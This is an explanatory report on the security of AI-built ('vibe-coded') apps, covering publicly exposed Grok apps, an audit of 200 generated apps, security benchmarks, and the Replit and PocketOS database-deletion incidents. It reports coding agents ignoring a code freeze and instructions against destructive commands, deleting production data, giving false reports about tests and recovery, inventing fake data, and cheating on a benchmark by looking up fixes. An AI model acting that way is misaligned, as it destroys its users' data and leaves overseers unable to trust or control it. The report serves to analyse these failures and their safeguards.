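The hospital material included a searchable list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group and an intensive care briefing on one patient, with her laboratory results. Elsewhere, Claroc found a fire department's live shift board and a contractor's timesheet. Any visitor could read 18 passwords in plain text in the timesheet's page code, though its builder may have thought that a password box protected the data. Claroc says it did not use the passwords, but nobody knows whether other strangers had found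 the material first.

The researchers also built two apps with made-up data and left "Anyone with the link" selected. Grok gave the first, a contact list, a database but no login. A visitor could add a contact, and the next visitor saw it. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four, and Grok added Google and X sign-in buttons without being asked. But the app's code made everyone who signed in a team member before checking membership, so everyone passed the check. An uninvited Google account could read every customer's details, edit one record and delete another.

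Two apps can't show how often Grok makes such mistakes, but a careful builder would have missed the fault in the second. If the garden centre manager had opened it in a private browser window, as Popular AI recommends, he would have seen a login screen and felt reassured. To find the fault, he would have had to sign in with an account that should not have had access.

### Builders choose, but from a preselected option

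The platforms replied that builders decide who can open their apps. Lovable said that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Wix said Base44 provides access controls and that turning them off takes a deliberate action. Replit's Amjad Masad said users can choose between public and private and change the setting with one click. In 2025, when the fault lay in Lovable's database rules, Masad had argued that nobody could expect novices to check security settings. His two positions are partly compatible, since choosing "private" is much easier than checking a database rule, but builders can only make that choice if they know it exists.

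Red Access found that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubts that educating everyone about security is feasible. He gave the example of his mother, who builds with Lovable and won't think about which users should have which rights. On this view, the platform in effect decides to make the app public for anyone who doesn't notice the setting.

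SpaceXSI gave Claroc a similar answer to the other platforms. It said that apps stay private until their creators publish them, and that its own employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc agrees that publishing takes a deliberate click. But in the paid account it used, the next screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected, with "Invited users" and "Only you" as the alternatives. The garden centre manager means to publish his rota, but he could click through that screen without deciding to let strangers read it.

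The default setting for employees suggests that SpaceXSI considers "Only you" safer for business material. Yet 24 of the open apps came from staff at SpaceXSI and X, the social network. They included a confidential onboarding plan for a new salesperson and a sales map of 594 accounts. Somebody may have changed the setting, or the staff may have published the apps from other accounts or before the company introduced that default.

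A safer default may therefore not be enough for a tool that people want to share. The manager would have to change "Only you" to share the rota, and choosing "Anyone with the link" is quicker than entering each employee's details under "Invited users". A clearer label, such as "Anyone on the internet who finds this address", might help.

A private default would add an unnecessary step for most builders, since about nine in ten of the open Grok apps were harmless. But the maker of a puzzle game would learn that it was private as soon as a friend complained that it wouldn't open, while the person who published the intensive care briefing might never hear from the strangers who read it. A platform could also select nothing in advance and ask every builder to choose, which would add one click for the game's maker.

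Neither study can show how much difference the default makes. ChatGPT's app builder would be a useful comparison because it defaulted to "Only me" when Claroc tried it, but Claroc did not count how many ChatGPT apps were open.

The problem isn't limited to beginners. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that administrators of websites built with Salesforce's business software sometimes gave guests access to internal data by mistake. The state of Vermont had at least five such sites, including one for pandemic unemployment benefits that exposed applicants' names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

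Zvi compares the exposed apps to the leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service, in which companies including Verizon left files open to the public. Many people in the security industry partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings. Amazon eventually changed the settings, and since April 2023 it has blocked public access to new storage areas by default.

The app builders have shown less sign of change. None of the three companies that answered Red Access's findings announced a new default, and Netlify did not reply. According to Popular AI, no reporting had established by 12 November 2026, two days after Claroc published its study, that SpaceXSI had changed the default for all users. Meta stopped the leak in Muse by turning off sharing altogether. Supabase's October change, which closes new database tables to browsers by default, would not help with a page that displays private data to everyone.

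### Tools the employer doesn't know about

Claroc found internal data from 30 organisations besides SpaceXSI and X, in fields including construction, healthcare and defence. Of these, 26 had more than 1,000 employees and six were in the Fortune 500. Organisations of that size usually have security staff, but the staff can't check apps they don't know about.

Suppose a hospital ward manager is tired of updating a spreadsheet and builds a shift planner in her lunch break. A request to the IT department might have taken months. Nobody asks her to have the app tested, because the hospital's procedures assume that software comes from the IT department or a supplier. She may have used a personal account, in which case the hospital can't take the app offline itself. If she leaves, the planner could stay online with her colleagues' phone numbers in it.

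SpaceXSI could take down its employees' 24 apps quickly because it runs the platform. The Hacker News reports that it did not take down other users' apps. The hospital would have to find the planner, work out who made it and ask her or the platform to close it. The hospital may also have legal duties to the people whose data the app exposed.

An employer can look for such apps with Red Access's method, searching for the platforms' domains together with the employer's own name. A search for the hospital's name on grok.me might find the shift planner, but only if a search engine has indexed it. Passive DNS records can list some of the apps that search engines miss, but nobody can tell from a name made of four random words which organisation an app belongs to, so somebody would have to open the apps to find out.

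Apps are easier to check before release than after, and sorting projects by risk can keep the checks from becoming a burden. The ward manager could start by answering what data the app holds and who needs to open it. If she has made a quiz for the staff party that holds no personal data, she can publish it without asking anyone. The shift planner contains names and phone numbers, so she would have to limit it to invited colleagues and have somebody outside the team try to get in, first without signing in and then with an uninvited account. An app with patients' records would need approval from the hospital's security staff before anyone entered a real patient's details.

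The rule should also apply when an app changes. The shift planner becomes riskier if somebody adds a column for the reason each person is absent. Yet the page looks much the same, and the ward manager has no new app to submit. She could ask the two questions again whenever she adds a new kind of data.

Such a rule works only if people follow it. If approval for a shift planner takes three weeks, the ward manager may publish it anyway and tell nobody. The hospital could help by paying for a platform where staff apps start out private, as SpaceXSI says its employees' apps do, and by answering simple requests within a day. Neither Red Access nor Claroc examined whether organisations with release rules had fewer exposed apps, so the case for such rules is based on common sense.

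### What an app store would check

A web app like the rota opens in a browser, so the manager can publish it without an app store review by Apple or Google. The platform may remove abusive sites afterwards. Red Access found sites on Lovable that impersonated Bank of America, FedEx and other companies to trick people into giving up personal information, and Lovable said it had started reviewing and removing them.

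If the manager turned the rota into a phone app and submitted it to Apple's App Store or Google Play, the store would review it. Both stores use automated checks and human reviewers to look for malicious code, crashes, prohibited content and breaches of payment and privacy rules. The developer has to link to a privacy policy and declare what data the app collects. If the app has a login, the developer also supplies a test account.

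A review like this would catch a rota app that crashes on opening, and perhaps one that asks for a phone's location without a reason. But the store receives only the part of the app that runs on the phone, while the database and server code stay with the developer or the hosting company. A reviewer with a test account would be no more able than Ben to spot a faulty access rule. The privacy declaration also comes from the developer, in this case the manager, who can't declare a leak he doesn't know about.

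Tea, an app in which women warn each other about men they have dated, topped Apple's US chart of free apps in July 2025 when strangers got into one of its storage systems. The company said the intruders had accessed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents users had submitted to verify their identity. A reviewer trying out the app on a phone would have had no reason to examine the online storage that held the images.

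## Flaws in 200 deployed apps, and what reduced them

Deng and colleagues examined the code of 200 live apps for security flaws of every kind. The scans of Lovable and Grok apps tested from outside for one kind of fault at a time, such as a table anyone could read or a page that opened without a login. Many other faults are easier to find by reading the code. The researchers then had a coding agent redo some of the faulty work to see which changes would have prevented the flaws.

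### How the researchers found and checked the flaws

Vibe-coded projects aren't labeled, so the researchers searched GitHub, a site where people publish code, for traces that coding agents leave. For example, Claude Code creates a folder named after itself, and Lovable lists itself as the author of the pages it builds. The search returned 74,800 projects. Filtering by size, documentation and purpose left 38,078, of which 9,041 met the 90% test for AI authorship. The typical project had about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits, which leaves little time for review.

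The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps running at a public address. Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited each app twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. Together they produced 11,150 reports of flaws, many of which described the same flaw in different words. After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that an AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidate flaws.

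Another agent then tested whether a stranger could exploit each candidate. It traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live app. This left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers checked each one independently and kept only those both considered exploitable, for a final count of 1,186.

That averages 56 reports, 11 distinct candidates and six confirmed flaws per app. If the garden centre manager had AI agents audit his plant shop this way, he would get a long list of reports. Nearly half of the distinct problems in it might not be real, and he couldn't tell which.

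The audit probably did not miss much. Two security researchers who had not helped design it reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing its results, and they found nothing the audit had missed. Because that sample was small, the audit could still have missed up to about 15% of flaws. It also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

### What was wrong with the apps

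Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all 984 live apps is probably between 86% and 94%. The 91% includes apps whose only flaw was minor, but Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the flaws high or critical in severity and only 9.36% low.

Three types accounted for 60% of the flaws:

| Type of flaw | What it could mean for the plant shop | Flaws | Apps affected |
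|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | Ben can read Chloe's delivery note | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | A stranger types code into a delivery note, and it runs when the manager opens the order | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failure | A stranger logs in as Chloe without her password | 176 | 51.5% |

About three-quarters of the access control flaws were in server code. One of the worst apps belonged to a healthcare provider. It exposed a large amount of customer information, and a second flaw let a stranger take full control of its server.

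Larger apps had more flaws. Those with over 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4, compared with 2.1 for those with up to 5,000. But the small apps had more flaws per line, so the manager can't assume that a simple app is safe.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two of the researchers read the faulty code, the comments in it and the history of changes to work out how each flaw had come about. They settled on eight causes:

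| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a necessary protection, and the agent left it out | 658 | 55.5% |
| The agent built a demo, with stand-ins for real security | 174 | 14.7% |
| A protection covered some parts of the app but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A fix for a visible error weakened a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| The app relied on a security step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
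| The agent postponed a protection and never added it | 50 | 4.2% |
| The code relied on a false technical assumption, such as an encryption function that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| The written instructions asked for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% |

One app went live with its password check postponed. The code looked up the visitor's email address and logged the visitor in, with a comment to add the check once the database had a place to store passwords. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could therefore log in as that customer. A builder who tested the login with her own email and password would have seen it work, and would have found the flaw only by typing a wrong password.

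In another app, the agent removed a protection while fixing a login problem. The login kept failing with an error from Supabase, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. Anyone who learned those details could get in. A builder could reasonably say "I can't log in, please fix it" and would have no reason to ask how the agent had fixed it.

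More than half of the flaws came from requirements that nobody had stated. The garden centre manager might ask for a box where customers can leave a delivery note. A professional developer would be expected to know that a browser might run the note as code, but the manager doesn't know this, so he wouldn't think to add that the app must treat the note only as text.

The 55.5% figure may include some flaws that builders unknowingly requested, because the researchers could identify an unsafe instruction only if it appeared in the project's files. One project's instruction file, for example, contained an instruction to disguise an OpenAI API key with a simple letter-shifting cipher so that it would be safe to publish. If a builder had typed the same request into a chat, it might not have appeared in the files, and the researchers could have attributed the flaw to an unstated requirement.

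Steps left to the user caused only 6.1% of the flaws, but they raise the question of responsibility most directly. One app saved copies of its database as backup files. The user was supposed to exclude these files when uploading the project to GitHub but didn't, so people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords ended up on a public site. An experienced developer would probably have excluded the files out of habit. Deng and colleagues argue that agents do most of the work while leaving users responsible for checks they lack the skill to make. They want the agent to make such checks itself before an app goes live.

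### Replaying 70 of the flaws

To find out what might have prevented the flaws, the researchers chose 70 that they could reproduce. These covered every cause except false technical assumptions, which were too hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again.

The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. One added a ready-made set of security instructions to the agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, standing instructions and checks. Because an agent's output varies, the researchers ran each of the eight configurations three times on each of the 70 flaws, for a total of 1,680 runs.

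| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned (out of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security-hardened harness | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
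| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code worked about as well as the hardened harness, and any builder can do it. It helped most with unstated requirements, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. The agent could evidently add many of these protections but often didn't unless the prompt suggested the app was for real use.

Asking the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference, perhaps because the request did not specify what to look for. In Vir and colleagues' experiment with planted faults, too, a prompt that listed what to check worked best.

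The detailed technical prompt did worst. After reading records of the runs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent had followed its instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They did not test this explanation separately. A builder who pastes technical advice from a forum into her prompt could end up with a less secure app. The result doesn't show that experts do worse, because an expert could also ask for the protections that the researchers deliberately left out of their prompts.

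The stronger model was no better than the baseline, and the weaker one, Luna, was clearly worse. Luna is Replit's default for paying subscribers, but Replit's agent has its own harness, so its apps may have a different flaw rate from the one measured here.

Security also varied by chance. In 22% of cases, three runs of the same task and configuration produced at least one secure result and at least one insecure one. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (Da Mota, 2026) found similar variation in whole apps. When Lovable built a wildlife-sighting app three times from the same prompt, an automatic code checker reported 59, 164 and 167 issues in the three versions. Most of these issues would make the code harder to maintain and had little to do with security.

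A measure that prevents more than half of all flaws can still leave many apps with at least one, because an app has many places where a flaw could arise. The percentages in the table apply to one flaw at a time. If an app has six such places, each with the baseline risk of 25.7%, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.743⁶, or about 83%. With the production-ready prompt, it is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. These are not estimates for real apps, because real risks are not independent and the 70 flaws came from tasks on which an agent had already failed once.

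In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent mentioned the risk in its working notes. Instead of fixing the flaw, it often added a warning, a recommendation or a comment in the code, which doesn't help someone who doesn't read code. Deng and colleagues suggest that the harness should stop the agent from finishing until it has dealt with any risk it has identified. They did not test this. It could help in those 90 runs, but not in the other 344, in which the agent never mentioned the risk.

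### What the audit can't show

The study had no comparison group of apps written by people, so it doesn't show whether the manager would have got a safer shop by hiring a developer. Deng and colleagues warn against directly comparing their numbers with those from OWASP, a foundation that publishes a standard list of web security risks. The audit found broken access control in 64% of apps and OWASP found it in 3.74%, but the two datasets cover different kinds of software, and the people who compiled them looked for flaws in different ways.

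The study also doesn't show that the builders were non-experts. Many beginners would never use Claude Code, which runs in a text-only command window, and people who publish documented code on GitHub may know more about programming than most of Lovable's customers. If many of the builders were programmers, apps by people with no training could be worse. But some of the 200 may have been hobby projects, built with less care than their makers would take with an online shop. The results were similar for Claude Code and Lovable projects, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one type of tool.

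All the projects were public, and private ones may differ. Using AI auditors is a smaller concern because people checked every flaw that counted. Claude Code may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but Copilot audited the same apps, and the independent review found nothing the audit had missed.

### What coding benchmarks add

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same tasks and testing the results automatically. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 features from open-source Python projects. Human programmers had originally written each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and a hidden set checked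 whether it was secure.

Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that produced the most working code, wrote working features in 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% were also secure. Some flaws were subtle. In one task, its password check responded faster in some cases than in others, so an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the responses.

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has since tested newer models on SusVibes tasks. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) gave results up to March 2026. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) added one result in June, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) added two in September.

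| Model and harness | Source | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | Compagna, March 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Cursor | Compagna, June 2026 | 72.6% | 29.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Haynes, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | Haynes, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

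The share of secure results has roughly tripled in about a year, but only 67 of the 156 working solutions that Fable 5.1 produced were secure. A builder who accepted every working feature would have accepted a security flaw more than half the time.

The harness made a large difference here too. Fable 5 produced secure code in 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. A professional can choose between these harnesses, but someone who builds on Lovable has to use the one Lovable provides.

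Scores can also be too high because agents cheat. The projects' histories still contained the original security fixes, and some agents looked them up despite instructions not to. One combination of model and harness did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Endor Labs now detects these cases and does not count them as successes.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a newer benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues, covers more kinds of software. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, ranging from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. Code for larger tasks was no less secure than code for small ones, which matters for vibe coding because builders usually ask for whole apps.

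The agents did best on flaws that careful coding prevents in any program. When the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved space, 34.3% of the six agents' solutions both worked and were secure. The share was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where an app reveals data it should withhold. A programmer can tell from the code how much space is reserved, but not whether customers are allowed to see each other's gate codes.

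Wu, Ge and colleagues also added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The share of working code hardly changed. The security gains fit the replay experiment, where a few words about production helped a lot, and are stronger evidence because they cover more tasks and models from several companies. But information exposure remained close to the bottom even with the added sentence.

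Hints helped much less in the original SusVibes study. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of its code that was secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly less of its code worked. Newer models may make better use of such advice, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Other benchmarks show how much a score depends on the tasks. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 105 C and C++ tasks, and the best combination produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of them. All of the tasks involved memory errors, which are rare in the languages that most generated web apps use, so the result is weak evidence about the plant shop. In *SecRepoBench*, agents only complete a partly written feature, and o3, an older OpenAI model, reached 53.5%. None of these percentages is the chance that a particular app is safe.

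### Are human programmers any better?

The benchmarks can't show whether agents or people write more secure code, because their makers chose tasks that people had got wrong. In SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, a human programmer had written a vulnerable version of every feature. Those first attempts would therefore score zero, lower than even an agent that was secure in 12% of tasks. A sample of tasks that people had handled well might favour the humans.

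Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a small comparison. They ran an automatic scanner on the agents' code to look for risks other than the original flaw. The scanner raised new warnings about 4.9% of the solutions that worked and were free of that flaw, or 4.9% of all solutions, depending on how one counts the total.

The study's definitions support the second reading. When the researchers discounted warnings that the human-written code also triggered, the figure fell to 2.6%. By this measure, the agents introduced more risks than people did, but when the researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand, about half were false alarms.

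A finding about programmers who use AI would not answer the question for the garden centre manager either. Deng and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-assisted programming as mixed, partly because developers can catch an agent's mistakes when they review its code. The manager can't do that, so the useful comparison for him is between an app that nobody has reviewed and one that a developer has written or checked. A trial could have both apps built from the same description of the shop, then have auditors look for flaws without knowing which was which.

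### What builders, platforms and model providers can do

The manager can ask for a production-ready, secure app, which takes little effort. He should also say who may see what, for instance that only the customer who placed an order and the shop's staff may read its delivery note, though neither the replay experiment nor the reminder test tried instructions this specific. He can type a wrong password to see whether the login rejects it. If the agent mentions a risk, he can ask it to fix the problem before he publishes.

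He would still need an expert for an app that holds other people's data. Haynes assumes that an engineer charging $100 an hour would take half an hour to review each of Fable 5.1's working solutions. Reviewing all 156 would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to produce them, and every one would need review because nobody knows in advance which are insecure. A whole app would take longer to review than a single feature. Deng and colleagues advise people to treat generated apps as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users.

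A platform can do more than any one builder because its harness applies to every app. It could add security instructions to each request, so the manager would not need to know how to word them. It could also have a second model review the first one's code. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution in 44% of tasks, while the best single model did so in 25.1%. This suggests that different models avoid different flaws, but the researchers did not test whether one model would catch another's mistakes.

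Model providers can train models for security directly. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, on tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for each task's hidden security risk or test for it. The researchers then trained Qwen to identify risks before writing code, write secure code, and write security tests. Training on examples of secure code alone had improved results on one set of tasks but worsened them on another.

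The broader training also helped with kinds of flaws it had not covered. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving such flaws, the most effective method raised the share of Qwen's solutions that were both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2%. The share that worked, secure or not, rose from 20.5% to 38.5%, so about half of the working solutions were still insecure.

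## An agent deletes live data: the Replit incident

A coding agent can also do harm while it is building an app, because it runs commands as well as writing code. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was posting about the project on X as he worked, so the record of the incident is unusually full, though it comes mostly from him.

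### What happened

Lemkin was building a website for searching a database of business contacts, and he did everything on Replit, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He was delighted at first. In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), a copy of The Register's news report.

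He then wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a test. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people that it had created.

Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes, which he called a "code and action freeze", but it deleted the production database anyway. The deletion happened on 17 July, according to a post dated 18 July and reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

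The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had "destroyed all database versions". On 19 July he posted that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. He went back to building the same day. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent violated another freeze.

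SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and "1,196+" company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports similar figures, more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, but they probably come from the same posts. These counts don't include the 4,000 fictional people.

The app had no customers when the agent deleted its database, so no working business came to a halt, although headlines about a "live" database suggest that one did. The app still hadn't launched when Lemkin wrote SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*. He had a bad couple of days but got his contacts back.

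### What the agent's explanations are worth

Some reports, including SFist (2025), say the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion. But in The Register's account of Lemkin's posts, the fake data came before the deletion, and Lemkin says they hid bugs. SaaStr also writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the only false statement it describes after the deletion is the one about recovery.

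Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but it is unclear what "this" was. SaaStr's account connects the warnings with the freeze. In The Register's report, the quotation follows the passage about fictional people, so he may have been forbidding invented data.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and had made a catastrophic error of judgement. Many reports repeated this as a confession. But when a language model is asked why it did something, it writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, which may have little to do with what caused the command. The same model had just given a confident but wrong answer about rollback, which SaaStr attributes to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. A log of the commands would be better evidence of what the agent did than its own account.

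### Why the freeze did not hold

Suppose the garden centre manager rebuilds his plant shop on Replit and wants to test a new order form by placing 50 fake orders and then deleting them. He should do this in a development database, which holds made-up customers for testing. The production database holds the real orders from Amira, Ben and Chloe. If the agent empties the production database, he no longer knows who has paid for what, whereas emptying the development database loses only some test data.

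Lemkin had a single database for both testing and live data, so any command the agent ran while experimenting could reach the real records. SaaStr writes that it had never occurred to the team that the two could share a database.

The freeze was a sentence in a chat, so like "Never give the answer" in the maths tutor's instructions, it made the unwanted action less likely but did not block it. The database never received that sentence. It checks the login details sent with a command to delete a table, and runs the command if the account has permission to delete tables.

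An instruction that nearly always works may not be enough, because agents take many steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent breaks the freeze in one step out of 10,000 and takes 500 steps a day for nine days. The chance that it breaks the freeze at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 36%. This is why repeating an instruction in capitals is a poor substitute for taking away a permission.

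If the agent's account can only read the production database, the database rejects any delete command the model writes. A confirmation step also works outside the model, because the platform blocks any deletion until the builder clicks a button that the agent can't click. Asking the agent to check with the builder first is weaker, since that is another instruction the agent might not follow.

### What Lemkin could have checked

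Lemkin could have discovered without reading any code that the development and published versions of his app shared a database. He could have added a customer called "Test Person" while working on the app, then looked for that customer in the published version. If Test Person appeared there, both versions were using the same data.

He could also have saved a copy of the contacts somewhere the agent couldn't reach, but he later wrote that he had trusted the agent with the database and had no manual backups. And he could have checked the agent's answer about rollback against Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, already explained that a rollback reverses "any database changes". Neon, which supplied the databases for Replit apps, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so a builder who believed the agent for a week could have lost the data permanently.

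None of these checks would have stopped the deletion. Lemkin might have moved the contacts elsewhere if he had found the shared database, but he had no switch to freeze the project or revoke the agent's permission to delete, and only Replit could have provided one.

In a post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not blame the user, Lemkin, and promised him a refund and a postmortem. A refund of Replit's charges does not settle who would have been liable if the data had been lost for good.

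### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. The company may already have been planning this, because Plushcap's summary of a Replit post on safe vibe coding, apparently from before the incident, lists the same separation among new features. Soon after the incident, heise online reported that the separation was in beta testing and would reach all users within weeks, without any action on their part.

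According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production database. Since February 2026, it has been able to read production data (Replit, *February 13, 2026*, 2026). It reads a copy, so it can't damage the original, but customers' details can still reach the model.

Live data can still disappear when the builder publishes an update. Suppose the manager asks the agent to rename the "delivery note" column to "instructions". The agent renames it in the development database, and publishing applies the change to the live one. Replit asks the manager to confirm that this is a renaming. If he doesn't, it drops the old column and every customer's delivery note with it. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets him try the app on a copy and waits for his approval, but he has to understand what he is approving.

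Restoring data is now easier in some ways, but the procedure differs from the one that recovered Lemkin's data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now does not change the database unless the builder selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Production data need a separate restore to an earlier point in time. A manager who remembered the 2025 incident and pressed rollback would get his old code back but not his lost orders. He would do well to practise a restore before he has real customers.

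Replit released the planning mode on 5 September 2025 to let people discuss a project with the agent without changing it (Replit, 2025). SaaStr noted that the mode would have helped during the freeze but would not enforce one. Replit's help pages describe the feature in two ways. On one page, the builder switches on a Plan toggle and can then ask questions without the agent modifying code or data. On another, planning needs no separate mode, and a builder who wants a plan without any changes should say so explicitly. If the second page reflects Replit's plans for the product, builders will again depend on a chat instruction to prevent changes, though the production database should remain out of the agent's reach either way.

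### Whether the changes work

Replit has not published figures on how often its agent destroyed data before and after the changes. The best argument for separate databases is that, if the separation is in place, the command that deleted Lemkin's contacts would now run on a development database.

The separation isn't always in place. Until 8 June 2026, almost a year after the incident, some older apps that had been copied from other apps still shared a database with the originals. An app may also use a database outside Replit, which the restriction on the agent doesn't cover. And some builders undo the separation themselves. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a builder who found two databases "a little annoying" asked how to go back to one. Another user suggested pointing the published app at the development database, which works but recreates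 the arrangement Lemkin had.

In another thread, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a builder reports that the agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. The builder had waited 24 hours for Replit's support team and feared the period for restoring the data would run out. The post is undated, so it may describe the old system.

Lemkin kept using Replit. By 2026 he was running SaaStr with three people and more than 21 AI agents, according to SaaStr's account of a conversation with Replit's team at its conference. His continued use is weak evidence that Replit's fixes worked, because he had also changed his own habits. He keeps more than ten years of SaaStr articles on a separate WordPress site because he doesn't trust an agent with them.

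### PocketOS, April 2026

Lemkin knows the software business well as a founder and investor, and he was an experienced customer of software developers, but he was close to a non-expert at building software himself. He wrote that the agent had produced database designs and logic he "didn't fully understand", and SaaStr presented the episode as a test of vibe coding without a developer. These accounts do not fit Fortune's description of the project as a software engineer's experiment.

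Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS already had the separation that Lemkin lacked. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before release, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, and that volume held the production database. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent had also been given written instructions not to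 run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked.

The separation failed because the agent could use an access token (a password for programs) that worked in both environments. Railway's system deleted the volume after a single command, without asking for confirmation. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the command deleted them too.

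| | Lemkin, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Founder and investor, not a developer | Founder of a software company |
| Instruction to the agent | Make no changes | Run no destructive commands unless asked |
| Test and live data | In one database | Separate, but the agent's token reached both |
| Confirmation before deletion | None reported | None |
| Recovery | Replit's rollback | Railway's help, after the normal backups had gone |

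The harm was greater at PocketOS because rental firms were relying on its software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry, reports a 30-hour outage. Staff began rebuilding records by hand. The entry also mentions significant data loss, but a later report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the incident ended well thanks to Railway.

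Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He had a reason to, since the alternative was to blame his own company's choice of token and backups. But the facts support him on the missing confirmation step, which no customer could have added to Railway's system.

Lack of expertise explains only part of the harm in Lemkin's case. A developer would probably have asked for a second database, kept a backup and tried the rollback before believing the agent. But PocketOS had professional tools and a staging environment, and its agent still reached the live data. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 another developer's agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

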